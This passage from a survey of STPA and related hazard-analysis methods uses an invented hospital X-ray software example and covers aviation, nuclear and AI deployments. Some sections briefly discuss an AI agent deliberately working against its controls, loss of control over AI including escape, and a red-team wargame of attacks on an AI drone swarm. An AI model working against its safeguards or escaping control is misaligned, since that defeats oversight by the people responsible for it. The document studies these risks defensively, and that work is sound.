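Leveson thinks that most major accidents follow this kind of slow movement towards danger. Her main example is the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which released a cloud of toxic methyl isocyanate in 1984. The plant was losing money, and the company had ordered cuts without considering how they might affect safety. Staff filled tanks beyond the half-full limit in the operating manual. The plant reduced maintenance and left critical jobs vacant when people called in sick. It also turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical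 at a safe temperature and raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, which removed an early warning. Almost all the factors were present before the event that triggered the accident.

Analysts can sometimes include gradual change in an STPA. When Leveson analysed the safety organisation that NASA set up after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, her unsafe control actions included letting standards weaken under outside pressure and letting exceptions become routine. She could include these because a chief engineer was responsible for the standards and a delegate for the exceptions. In the hospital, nobody is responsible for whether ward doctors look at routine images, so the analysts have no controller to whom they could assign a similar unsafe control action.

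### Three methods applied to one AI deployment

Carlucci and colleagues tried to cover more of these gaps by applying two other methods alongside STPA. They reconstructed their generic company from public documents and do not claim that any real company works exactly as their model does.

The first of the two, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), comes from Fleming's (2015) doctoral thesis at MIT, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*. It is meant for the stage when a system exists only as a "concept of operations", a document that describes in ordinary prose who will do what. Such documents rely on many unstated assumptions. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) explains the procedure. Analysts start from losses and hazards, as in STPA. They then identify what the text says about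 each part of a control loop: the controller, the actuator that carries out its commands, the controlled process and the sensor. They use this information to build a control structure and look for hazardous scenarios in it. The paper demonstrates the method on a US Federal Aviation Administration plan to guide aircraft along computed paths from gate to gate.

Fleming and Leveson justify STECA as a separate method by saying that STPA works better on more mature designs. But Leveson's other paper from the same year says that analysts can perform STPA early in concept development, as does the handbook, so the two methods overlap a good deal. The practical difference is that STECA starts from a text, so analysts record what the text fails to specify. An STPA team drawing its own diagram can easily fill such a gap with a sensible guess and forget that it was a guess. If the hospital's plan said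 that "the threshold will be reviewed regularly", a STECA analyst would record that the plan names no reviewer and no information for the reviewer to use, and would thus identify the missing controller.

AI companies do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from company safety frameworks, risk reports, other documents and enacted laws. They turned it into a control structure with 21 rows and labelled each element as stated, implied or absent in the sources. This first pass produced about 50 completeness and consistency items, including actions with no named controller, missing feedback, and doubts about whether a documented control loop was adequate. In a second pass, the team compared the resulting requirements with other evidence and judged each one evidenced, violated or unknown. An outside auditor would need the company to disclose the information behind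 each unknown.

The 50 items are absences, not hazards. An item can mean that a company lacks a control or only that it hasn't published a description of one, and the team says it cannot tell which. The team also states that it assumed practices universal in the industry were in place even if the documents did not mention them, so a stricter team would have counted more absences.

The STPA covered a smaller structure in more depth. The scenarios the paper highlights concern timing. For example, a controller recognises the need to act, but a slow decision procedure delays the command until it is useless. Evaluating the AI model alone would not reveal this problem, because it lies in the organisation around the model.

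For gradual change, the team used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed. FRAM analysts describe a system as a set of functions, meaning activities that people or machines carry out. Each function has up to six aspects. For the hospital's function "to report on a scan", they might be:

| Aspect | Meaning | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
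| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | A scan reaches the top of a reading list |
| Output | What the function produces | The radiologist's report |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The full image has loaded |
| Resource | What it uses up | The radiologist's working time |
| Control | What regulates how it is done | The department's reporting guidelines |
| Time | Limits on when it happens | The one-hour limit for urgent findings |

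Two functions are coupled when the output of one serves as a different aspect of the other, such as its input. For instance, the radiologist's report is an input to the ward doctor's function "to treat the patient". Analysts then ask how each function varies on ordinary days, and what would happen if several varied at once while each stayed within its acceptable range. Hollnagel calls a harmful combination of this kind resonance.

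In an invented example, the hospital's software normally marks 5 scans urgent per hour, and the radiologists can read 6. They can keep up if 15% more scans arrive, or if slightly worse images lead to 15% more urgent marks, since either change raises the rate to 5.75. They can also keep up if their own speed drops 15%, to 5.1 scans per hour. If all three happen on the same day, about 6.6 urgent scans arrive per hour and the radiologists read 5.1. The backlog grows by 1.5 scans an hour, and after about three and a half hours a newly marked scan has to wait more than an hour. H-1 can then occur even though everyone has worked normally.

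Carlucci and colleagues modelled the AI deployment with six functions and derived four such patterns. One consists of many small, reasonable adjustments that all reduce safety margins. In another, an upgrade changes the AI model's behaviour overnight while the arrangements around it still suit the old version. This could also happen when the X-ray software's supplier sends an update. The team discarded two further patterns, one because it was unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

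The team acknowledges that it had to apply FRAM well beyond its intended use. The method is meant for analysts who can observe how people actually work, but the team had only documents describing how the work should be done. FRAM also assumes that machines vary little, an assumption the team had to override for an AI agent. Finally, it assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best, so it does not suit an agent that deliberately works against its controls.

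Carlucci and colleagues conclude that the methods complement one another and suggest using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM. The examples support the view that different questions reveal different problems. They are weaker evidence that combining the methods closes the gaps, because the same small team ran all three on largely the same public sources and aligned the FRAM functions with the STPA control structure. If that structure omitted an important group of people, the FRAM model probably did too. Without operational data, the team also could not confirm that the hazards it found occur in practice.

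The paper says that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly produce different control structures and different sets of hazards. Analysts have to decide what counts as a loss, where the system ends and who counts as a controller, and the methods make those decisions visible without settling them. The paper treats this variation as normal for qualitative methods. The variation also causes gaps, because one competent team can miss a hazard that another would find. The paper does not measure how large the differences would be, though other researchers have measured agreement between analysts. It also uses large language models to suggest loss scenarios and FRAM patterns, and warns that this can skew which ones get considered. It describes the results as a set of candidates rather than a complete list.

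### Second methods and independent reviewers

A second method is most useful when its model has different parts from STPA's. FRAM analysts at the hospital would list what ward doctors do with an image, whether or not anyone regards it as control, so they could notice the doctors who have stopped looking at the images. But if the team reused the STPA's list of losses and system boundary, FRAM would not correct a missing loss or a boundary drawn too tightly. To fix those, the team has to return to the first step and ask again who could be harmed and where the system ends.

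Independent reviewers can question those choices more easily because STPA puts them on paper. A reviewer who has worked nights in radiology will probably notice that one row cannot represent a change of shift. But someone reading a finished analysis will mostly check what it contains. Reviewers can help counter this by drawing a control structure before seeing the team's version, because each difference between the two then needs an explanation.

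Two separate analyses even allow a rough estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake from two catches. If one team finds n₁ scenarios, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the hospital's first team finds 24 scenarios, the second finds 20, and 16 are the same. The estimated total is 24 × 20 / 16 = 30. Together the teams have found 28, so about two remain. A hospital that took this estimate literally would be misled, because the formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. If neither team's model can express a scenario, neither team can find it, and the estimate leaves it out. Two teams of radiologists might produce almost identical lists and estimate that no scenarios remain, even though neither team knew that the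 purchasing department had ordered a new scanner.

### Recording assumptions and checking them

An analysis that was right when it was finished can become wrong later. Leveson proposes that engineers write down the assumptions on which a system's safety depends and check them while the system is in use. She did this for TCAS, the equipment on airliners that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that no aircraft would fly faster than 600 knots, so TCAS must handle two aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots. They also assumed that traffic would not exceed 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile for the 20 years after 1990. If either assumption stops being true, engineers who have a record of it can trace which parts of the design depend on it.

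People can record only the assumptions they notice, but they can find more by checking what the model leaves out, because each omission implies an assumption. The hospital's analysts drew four controllers, which implies that nobody else affects how the software marks scans. A context table without a scanner column implies that the choice of scanner doesn't matter. If a team writes these assumptions down, someone who would never have thought to ask about scanners may read that the choice doesn't matter and object.

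Recording an assumption does not help if nobody checks whether it still holds. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. The designers of the air traffic arrangements had assumed that pilots who received conflicting instructions would follow TCAS rather than the ground controller, that airlines would train pilots to do so, and that two controllers would be on duty. Leveson writes that the airline's training had not matched the designers' assumption for a long time. Apparently either nobody had the job of checking the training, or whoever had the job did not do it. The control centre had also been leaving only one controller on duty at night for some time, and both facts were available before the accident.

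Leveson calls a sign of this kind a leading indicator: a warning that an assumption is no longer true, or is becoming dangerously weak, which gives people time to act before an accident. She wants each indicator to come with the assumption behind it, a way and a time to check it, and an action that people agree on in advance. Agreeing beforehand matters because people who are under pressure tend to explain bad news away. The hospital might start with these invented entries:

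| Assumption | How and when to check it | What to do if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ward doctors look at most images marked routine | Count monthly how many of these images they open | Stop counting on them as a safeguard and shorten the routine wait |
| The software's training data included every scanner type in use | Ask the supplier before buying a scanner | Have radiologists read the new scanner's images without the software's sorting |
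| No scan with an urgent finding waits on the routine list for more than an hour | Have radiologists report each case as they find it | Treat the patient at once, then review the hazard analysis |

The second entry is what Leveson calls a signpost, a foreseeable change for which the organisation prepares a response in advance. Unlike the others, the third check fails only after H-1 has occurred. Leveson says such a check probably comes too late to prevent a loss, but she still calls for a complete review of the safety process whenever a hazard occurs. The third check is also better at finding unmodelled hazards, because radiologists will see a missed collapsed lung whatever caused it, even if the cause is a scanner that nobody considered.

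No organisation can monitor everything, so Leveson assigns indicators only to assumptions that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how probable failure is. She ranks the indicators by the severity of the hazards they relate to. This avoids probability estimates that nobody can justify, but the list can still be long. An early version of the approach produced a list of 250 risks in NASA's new safety organisation, though design measures could deal with most of them without continual checks. NASA had been collecting 600 measurements a month before the loss of *Columbia*, and none of them helped to predict it.

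Leveson also reports a trial at a drinking-water treatment plant, where Ioannis Dokas and colleagues used an extension of STPA to look for warning signs. They identified 43, of which 37 were new to the plant and 6 were already in daily use. Managers and staff thought 14 of them important enough to add to the plant's safety management system. The trial is good evidence that the plant had been overlooking useful signs, but it does not show whether the new signs would warn of an accident.

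Indicators can also fail because nobody acts on them. Two years before the Bhopal disaster, an audit reported most of the practices that led directly to it, but the company never made sure the plant corrected them. If an accident comes without warning, Leveson recommends that the organisation find out whether it had no suitable indicator, failed to check one or failed to respond. If it had none, she would also ask why, because the reason may point to other assumptions that nobody is checking.

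### Comparing operations with the analysis

Leading indicators start from assumptions that a team has already identified, whereas the method in *Active STPA* (Silva Castilho, 2019), an MIT doctoral dissertation, starts from events. Safety staff at an airline collect unusual events from flight data and voluntary reports and compare them with the existing STPA. If an event does not fit, they reconsider the analysis's assumptions about people and the environment and add new defences. Silva Castilho criticises most indicators now used in aviation as reactive, because they measure only whether a parameter has exceeded a limit.

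At the hospital, a radiologist might report that a scan showing a collapsed lung waited four hours on the routine list. The safety analyst finds that the STPA already lists this unsafe control action (UCA), but the cause given there is that the patient was scanned lying down, and this patient was standing. The analyst investigates and learns that the image came from a scanner installed that month. The team can then add the scanner to its model and send images from it directly to radiologists. An ordinary incident review might have recorded one more missed finding and left the analysis unchanged.

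The comparison takes judgement. *Active STPA* has since been used outside aviation, and in *Using Active STPA in Cybersecurity Data Analysis* (2024), a workshop presentation, a safety analyst decides whether new data require an update. An analyst attached to the existing model could treat an event that does not fit it as a one-off.

The method also depends on which events reach the analyst. Airlines can record more than 1,000 parameters per flight, far more than their staff can study. *Monitoring safety during airline operations* (2017), another MIT thesis, therefore uses STPA and its assumptions to decide how to analyze the data. That saves effort, but people are less likely to notice what the model omits if the same model determines what they look for. Voluntary reports are a useful second source because a pilot or radiologist can describe something no analyst asked about, although Leveson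 warns that people often don't report errors.

### Searching for unknown scenarios

Car manufacturers face the same problem with cameras and driver-assistance software that work as specified but misread a situation on the road. ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, developers need to improve the design or limit where people can use the function. Unknown hazardous scenarios, often called "unknown unsafe", are the hardest to deal with. Developers have to search for these, for example with randomised simulations and long trials on real roads, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they do not have to show that no unknown scenarios remain.

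Such a search can expose an unmodelled hazard because the road or the hospital supplies the cases instead of the analysts' diagram. STPA can still help, by suggesting conditions that deserve extra tests. Rare combinations are the main difficulty. If a dangerous combination turns up in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent, the probability that it never appears in n cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

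Suppose one scan in 10,000 combines an unusual body position with a faulty detector in a way that hides a collapsed lung. The hospital tests the software on 2,000 scans over ten days. The chance that the trial contains no such scan is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the hospital would need about 30,000 scans, or 150 days. In practice, nobody would know the rate beforehand, because the scenario is unknown.

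Even a long trial covers only the conditions that exist while it runs, so it would include no images from a scanner the hospital buys the following year. The people running the trial also have to recognise bad outcomes. If they look only for urgent scans that waited too long, they will count the patient with the unnecessary chest drain as a success, because a radiologist read that scan within the hour.

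## Modelling systems that contain learned components

Analysts of conventional software can usually read the rule behind a decision, as they could in the missile-interceptor case, but a learned component offers no such rule. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute add that AI models take in raw data instead of structured inputs and hold statistical relationships instead of explicit logic.

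### How training affects the four steps

The hospital's X-ray software ends with an ordinary rule that marks a scan urgent if its score reaches a threshold. But the score comes from a network with millions of numerical parameters learned in training. A developer could print every parameter and still not know why one clear image of a collapsed lung scored low. This causes the most trouble in STPA's fourth step, where analysts have to explain why the software didn't mark the scan urgent and can only do so by proposing explanations and testing them.

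The software's process model is just as hard to inspect. Thomas's rule was that a controller can avoid a hazardous context only if its process model includes the variables that define that context. Suppose many of the training images of collapsed lungs came from patients who already had a chest drain. A drain is easy to see, so the software might learn to give high scores to images that show one. The analysts would write "urgent finding present" in its process model, but the variable that raises the score would be closer to "drain present". The software would do well on test images from the same source but miss untreated patients, who most need to be marked urgent.

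The people who chose those training images therefore influenced which patients wait, but the hospital's control structure doesn't include them. They may have worked in another country, years before the hospital bought the software. This is a problem for the first two steps of STPA, which set the system boundary and identify the controllers. As with the person who sets the threshold, if analysts leave out the data team, they won't ask what the team needed to know or who could have told it.

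Retraining can also make a correct analysis out of date. In an invented example, the software's supplier tests each version on 120 scans with urgent findings:

| Patient's position | Scans | Old version marks urgent | New version marks urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 100 | 90 | 96 |
| Lying down | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Total | 120 | 106 | 108 |

The supplier releases the new version because the total has improved, but missed findings among patients lying down have doubled from 4 to 8. The hospital's control structure and list of unsafe control actions (UCAs) have not changed.

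Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, compare humans and AI models as "somewhat inscrutable black boxes". Nobody can read a radiologist's decision rule, yet STPA has always included human controllers. This is a good reason to think that STPA can accommodate learned components without a new theory of accidents. But a hospital can ask a radiologist why she passed over a scan, and ten radiologists are unlikely to share all their blind spots. One version of the software reads all 200 scans a day with the same blind spots, and an update can change them overnight.

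### Adding the developers to the control structure

The obvious remedy is for the model to include the people who train the component. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) found that analysts had rarely done this. It reviewed 31 papers published between 2015 and 2023, selected from 144 that matched its search terms, and only 2 of the 31 modelled a development process as well as the system in operation. Autonomous road vehicles were the most common subject.

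The team's own method, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for preparing data, training the model, evaluating it and deploying it. Developers become controllers, and their design decisions become control actions. For the hospital, the new part of the structure might look like this (the rows are invented):

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's data team | The training images | Selects images; labels findings | Developers' questions about doubtful labels |
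| Supplier's developers | The learned component | Set up training; retrain the component | Results on the test images |
| Supplier's release manager | The version that hospitals run | Releases a version; withdraws a version | Total number of findings caught in the test |
| Hospital's software manager | The software in this hospital | Sets the threshold; installs a version | The supplier's release notes |

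The analysts can now write a UCA that they could not write using the hospital's first structure: "Release manager releases a version when it misses more urgent findings than the old version in some group of patients." This could happen because the release manager sees only the total, 108 out of 120. The supplier could fix this by reporting results separately for each body position and scanner type. The table also shows that the hospital's software manager sets the threshold but hears nothing about missed findings.

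Qi and colleagues demonstrate DeepSTPA on an automatic emergency brake for cars. The brake's controller is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, often in simulation, and learns which ones earn the most reward. Training uses no fixed dataset, so the developers prepare simulated scenarios and a reward function, the formula that scores the program's behaviour. The resulting UCAs include "incomplete reward function design" and "wrong hyperparameter setting" (a hyperparameter is a setting that developers choose for the training process).

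Qi and colleagues say that the original STPA cannot identify these UCAs without modelling development. That is true if the control structure covers only the brake in operation, but analysts following the handbook can also include the developers. The control structure for health information systems, for instance, included software updates. DeepSTPA makes modelling development a routine step, which is worthwhile if only 2 of 31 papers had done it.

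Its entries would be more useful if they specified a context. A developer already knows not to choose a "wrong" setting. A fuller entry might be "developer gives no penalty for unnecessary hard braking when the simulation includes a car following closely". From this, the developer can see what to add to the reward function and what to test.

Including development in the model corrects an omission, since the data team and the release manager control what happens to patients. Analysts must still think of the right variables. For example, a supplier that reports results by body position and scanner type could miss a decline in results for children. *RL-STPA* (2026) takes a related approach, reinterpreting the steps of STPA for control policies learned through reinforcement learning.

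The new rows add considerable work. The hospital's first control structure had nine control actions, and these rows add eight. Each action can have up to 16 top-level scenarios (four types of UCA times four classes of scenario), so the maximum rises from 144 to 272. The hospital would also need information that the supplier may not want to share to assess many of the new scenarios.

### Looking inside the network

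DeepSTPA also adds the layers of the learned component's neural network to the control structure. Each layer transforms the output of the one before. Qi and colleagues added the layers because they found no earlier paper that applied STPA to anything smaller than a whole component.

Some of the resulting entries concern settings that a person can check. A convolutional layer slides a small window across an image, and developers choose the window's size and how far it moves each time. DeepSTPA lists setting either value too large as a UCA, because the layer then extracts too little information. In the X-ray software, such a layer might lose the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung. By the handbook's definition, however, the oversized setting is a cause and belongs in the fourth step, while the UCA is that the software does not mark the scan urgent.

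Another entry shows how much the layer model leaves unexplained. The braking program estimates the future reward of each possible action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. If Q̂(s, a) is its estimate for action a in situation s, the choice is:

a* = argmaxₐ Q̂(s, a)

DeepSTPA lists a gap between the estimated value and the true maximum as a UCA, but a gap is dangerous only if it leads to the wrong action. For example, if braking is really worth 8 and coasting 5 (invented figures), a program that estimates 18 and 15 still brakes, even though both estimates are 10 too high. If it estimates 6 and 7, each is wrong by only 2, but the car coasts towards the vehicle in front. Even perfect estimates would not help if the reward function left out something that matters for safety.

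Analysts would therefore need to know which traffic situations reverse the order of the estimates. They can't learn this from a diagram of the layers, which shows the operation each layer performs but not what the network learned in training. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller list of causes would require experts in reinforcement learning. This part of DeepSTPA mostly moves the omission to a more detailed model. It could also take a great deal of work, since a network with 100 layers, each with a single control action, would have up to 1,600 top-level scenarios.

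The paper compares DeepSTPA with another team's STPA of an emergency brake and rates its own results "comprehensively" where it rates the earlier ones "partially". The people who invented the method also assigned the ratings, and the paper gives no counts of hazards or causes. They recognise that the new control structure was bound to produce more entries. They rate both time and difficulty "high" for DeepSTPA and "low" for STPA, and these ratings are easier to believe because they count against the method.

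### Drawing boundaries around the work

*From Silos to Systems*, by Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon, also includes development but concentrates on organisations. It presents a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), developed from three case studies. The first concerned a linear regression model that warns doctors in the Netherlands of sepsis in premature babies. The second concerned a reinforcement learning system that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes in Canada, without a person approving each one. The third concerned artists who use text-to-image models to plan videos.

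PHASE changes the first step of STPA most. Developers can choose data and designs but have little control over what a model learns, so analysts using the guideline draw boundaries around processes such as collecting data, building the model and using it. Each of the three cases had three boundaries, each with its own control diagram. PHASE also prompts analysts to consider social losses alongside injuries and poor performance. For the artists, the losses included reduced creativity and diversity.

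In the second step, the guideline warns that an AI model's role can change. The sepsis model informs doctors if they are free to ignore its warning, but in effect controls them if their hospital requires them to act on it. The same could happen in radiology. Suppose X-ray software put a coloured flag on urgent scans, and radiologists could read the scans in any order. If management then told them to read flagged scans first, the flag would become a control action even though the software had not changed.

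PHASE makes few changes to the third step, but analysts can use its diagrams to find UCAs that an audit of the model would miss. In the text-to-image case, developers might choose a poor threshold for a safety filter, or have too little time before launch to meet the safety requirements. The sepsis model could pass an accuracy test while doctors misunderstand its warnings and misdiagnose patients.

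A drawback is that separate boundaries encourage analysts to list causes as hazards. The guideline's worked example is COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. One of the hazards listed is low-quality data, which Leveson and Thomas would treat as a cause. Listing it as a hazard gives the data team something to act on. But "low quality" could mean many things, and only a few of them would make the prediction unfair to a particular defendant. A more useful entry for the X-ray supplier would be "the training images include few patients lying down", linked to H-1, the hospital's hazard of a patient waiting too long.

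Rismani and colleagues reply that shared control actions and feedback connect the boundaries, so interactions between them remain visible. This works only if analysts follow the links through several diagrams. The team found such a link in the text-to-image case, where model developers often use data that another group collected earlier and have no way to report problems to that group. A diagram that covered only the developers might have shown the data simply as an input.

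The case studies support the claim that analysts can use STPA this way, but they don't measure how many hazards PHASE finds or misses. The lead author performed all three analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. The information available also varied between cases. For the sepsis model, it came mainly from one meeting and a published paper. The insulin case involved monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months, and the text-to-image case drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The team recommends that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists, which would take more work.

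### When the model changes after the analysis

For the fourth step, PHASE adds a class of loss scenarios in which a model's capabilities change faster than the safeguards around it, for example through retraining or wider use. *From Silos to Systems* describes this class as unique to AI. That seems too strong, because conventional software is also updated, and Leveson's account of Bhopal concerns safeguards that no longer matched the plant. Learned components make such changes harder to see, however, because a line-by-line comparison of two versions of a network does not show a developer which patients will be affected.

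Under the guideline, analysts should update their work as the system changes, especially when the control diagram changes. Retraining the X-ray software leaves the diagram unchanged, so the hospital would do better to reopen the analysis whenever the software version, the scanners or the mix of patients changes. It can do this only if somebody records which version marked each scan. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis, and includes unlogged model calls and outputs attributed to different model versions among the hazards.

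In their analysis of a generic AI company, Carlucci and colleagues list a mismatch between the safeguards and the capabilities or autonomy of the model in use as a separate hazard. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that safeguards must match or exceed the model's capabilities at all times. If this constraint is violated, a second one requires the system to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model can do.

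At the hospital, the second constraint could mean testing each new version on past scans before installing it, and sending patients in any group it handles badly straight to a radiologist. This would catch the decline among patients lying down if the hospital sorted the results by body position. If the hospital looked only at the total, it would repeat the supplier's mistake. The constraint makes someone responsible for looking for a mismatch but doesn't specify what to measure.

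### Classifying the causes of lost control

Barrett and colleagues took a different approach to the fourth step, using the control loop to sort the causes of "loss of control" over AI. The term has many meanings, from a sudden escape by a powerful system to a slow growth in society's dependence on AI. In their model, people are the controller and the AI is part of the process they control. Control may fail because people use a poor decision rule, misunderstand the AI, or receive inadequate feedback. It may also fail because a command does not get through or the AI does not act on it.

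Analysts can use the resulting table as prompts. One prompt concerns dependence, where people know they should stop an AI system but are unwilling to. Suppose the hospital cut a radiologist's post because the software saved time. If the software later starts missing collapsed lungs, management may hesitate to switch it off because too few radiologists remain to read every scan quickly. None of the hospital's earlier scenarios included this hesitation. Other prompts cover people who overestimate or underestimate an AI's capabilities.

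The table replaces part of the "Etc." in Thomas's list of causes with specific suggestions, but the control structure stays the same. It covers only one simple control structure, and only while the AI is operating. Barrett and colleagues excluded development, groups of interacting AI agents, and systems in which an AI is the controller, so the table does not cover the X-ray software's own marking decisions. They tried the table on a hypothetical monitoring system and found it easy to apply. They did not test whether analysts find more with the prompts than without them, and they say that no hazard analysis technique they know of can guarantee completeness.

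### Experience with language models

*Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) describes the STPA that led to more than 100 proposed mitigations. The system analysed was a fairly modest tool that searches weekly reports at the Aerospace Corporation, which works on US space programmes. One language model picks out passages with a negative tone, which may describe risks. A second compares these passages and flags those from different customers that are at least 65% similar, so that a person can check whether the customers have the same problem.

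The team started from hazards, turned each into a constraint and asked what could enforce it. This led to 13 control structures. In one, a developer tunes the first model until its false alarm rate is low enough. In another, the chief engineer's office tells managers to include bad news in their reports. This instruction matters because even a perfect language model cannot find a risk that nobody wrote down.

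Crombie and Byrne treated each model as a component with measurable error rates and made people responsible for its training data, tuning and inputs. They did not try to explain what the models had learned. This approach takes much less work than modelling layers and gives engineers requirements they can test. However, like the supplier's total, an acceptable overall error rate can hide a high one for a particular kind of report.

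They also began an STPA of a planned system that uses a neural network to find faint objects in infrared images. Here they focused more on design faults than on development. The design includes monitors on the network's inputs and outputs, but these also need training or tuning. A monitor may detect images unlike those the network was trained on, but the analysts then have to ask the same questions about the monitor as about the network.

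In *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, Schulker (2024) of the Software Engineering Institute proposed applying STPA to a tool that would answer questions about military planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages each. Schulker argued that developers already had plenty of principles, benchmarks and testing tools for AI but no good way to tell which were relevant to a particular use, and that starting from the losses would help them choose.

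Walsh and colleagues later tested what an STPA of an AI-enabled system had missed. Their exercise involved an imaginary swarm of surveillance drones with an AI agent, a computer vision model and one human operator. A defending team used STPA-Sec, a version of STPA that covers attacks as well as accidents. An attacking team, which had incomplete knowledge of the design, used a modified form of the same method.

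Both teams listed the same four losses, but the defenders missed one hazard, a drone becoming uncontrollable. The attackers then proposed 21 attacks, 20 of which were relevant to the defenders' system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and 10 were at least partly successful in the exercise. The teams needed a practical test to find out whether the proposed defences against one attack would work.

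Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks and helps attackers look beyond the AI model to the rest of the system. The defenders foresaw 10 attacks, which supports this conclusion, but the figures also show how much one competent team can overlook. The missed hazard, that the drone could become uncontrollable, had little to do with learned components, since it also applies to drones without AI. A second team found this hazard, which a more detailed model of the AI might not have revealed.

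## What comparisons show about the hazards STPA finds and misses

The drone exercise was unusual because it counted what an STPA team had missed. In most comparisons, engineers apply STPA to a system that another method has already covered and report what is new. Such studies provide good evidence of gaps in the older analyses but much less evidence about gaps in STPA. STPA's developers also took part in many of these studies.

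### Software that shuts down both engines

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes one of the more detailed comparisons, a project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). After some training, about 20 specialists from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian aviation regulators, and the International Civil Aviation Organization applied STPA to real aircraft systems that had already gone through the standard safety assessments. The project then compared their results with in-service events they had not known about.

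One of these systems deals with an engine stuck at high thrust. If this happens while the pilots are abandoning a take-off, the software should shut the engine down. The same command is a UCA in flight. The analysts reason that for the software to give that command in flight, its process model would have to show that the aircraft is on the ground and the engine is stuck. The software would infer a stuck engine if measured thrust was high while the pilots were commanding low thrust. The analysts then look for ways those readings could occur with nothing broken. One possibility is that a pilot has just pulled the thrust levers back and the engine has not yet slowed down.

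vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, list three flaws from the project that could make software shut down both engines. One needs two failures at once, and another needs a single failure that affects several software systems. The third needs no failure at all: three systems interact badly if someone moves the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions. Regulators had already certified these systems, and aircraft were flying with them.

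Both engines of an aircraft shut down in 2016, and the same thing happened on another flight in 2018. The second aircraft landed safely but was stuck on the runway because the crew could not restart the engines. Maintenance staff found no failed component. According to vanHoudt and Thomas, the flaws behind both events exactly matched those STPA had identified.

Thomas and Van Houdt trace the discovery back to an analysis that Rolls-Royce presented in 2014. The company's engine control had passed the standard reviews and flown for two years. STPA then revealed a scenario in which a single cause could defeat several safeguards at once, along with 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and the company had to make several late design changes. These changes are strong evidence that the findings mattered, since a manufacturer is unlikely to redesign an engine control after two years of flying over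 a trivial finding. The shutdowns of 2016 and 2018 came later, in other engine controls that had the same purpose but had been approved without STPA.

However, these events cannot show how often STPA misses a flaw. The standard analyses had overlooked the causes of both shutdowns, so STPA could only match or outperform them. A fairer test would include flaws that the standard methods caught and count how many STPA missed.

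The older methods might also have found some of these flaws if analysts had applied them more skillfully. vanHoudt and Thomas say that the 2018 design violated an existing regulation and that reviewers overlooked this. Two of the three flaws involve component failures, which a fault tree can represent. The third is a better argument for STPA because it involves no failure, so a method that starts from failures has no starting point for finding it.

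STPA's developers were closely involved. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors. The specialists did not know about the events, but an instructor who knows about them can unintentionally steer a group towards the right part of a system.

The project also asked the specialists for their opinions, and all of them said that STPA can identify relevant interactions that current methods may overlook. When asked whether STPA would catch the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, 69% said yes, 6% said no and 25% gave no answer. The percentages fit a group of 16 people, which would mean 11 said yes. Over 80% of the participants had worked in certification and safety assessment, so their views deserve attention. But they had just taken a course in STPA, and the 737 MAX's problems were already well known after its crashes in 2018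 and 2019.

### Tests against fault trees and other methods

*Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018), a presentation to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes what Thomas calls a blind test of STPA on a system that pumps water into a reactor during an accident. Steam drives the pump's turbine, and a controller opens or closes a valve to regulate the flow. The real system had developed a problem in service although no component had failed. The STPA identified this problem through a UCA in which the controller opens the valve further when the turbine is already running too fast.

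Thomas lists 14 detailed causes for this UCA, including a delayed signal, a misaligned switch and a failed sensor. A correct entry in a long list is weaker evidence for STPA than one in a short list, because a long enough list will contain almost any cause. The presentation doesn't include the team's size or results for other methods.

Thomas and Van Houdt summarise a later comparison, which Thomas presented in 2020. Separate teams of professionals applied STPA, fault tree analysis and FMEA to a cooling system with automatic controls and human operators. None of the teams knew about the incidents that had occurred once the real system was running. Only the STPA results included the design flaws behind those incidents, such as unsafe automatic behaviour and undocumented assumptions about the operators. Because all the teams had the same chance to find the flaws, this is stronger evidence than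 a study that adds STPA to a finished analysis. The summary omits the size of the teams, the number of flaws, and how the judges decided that an entry matched an incident.

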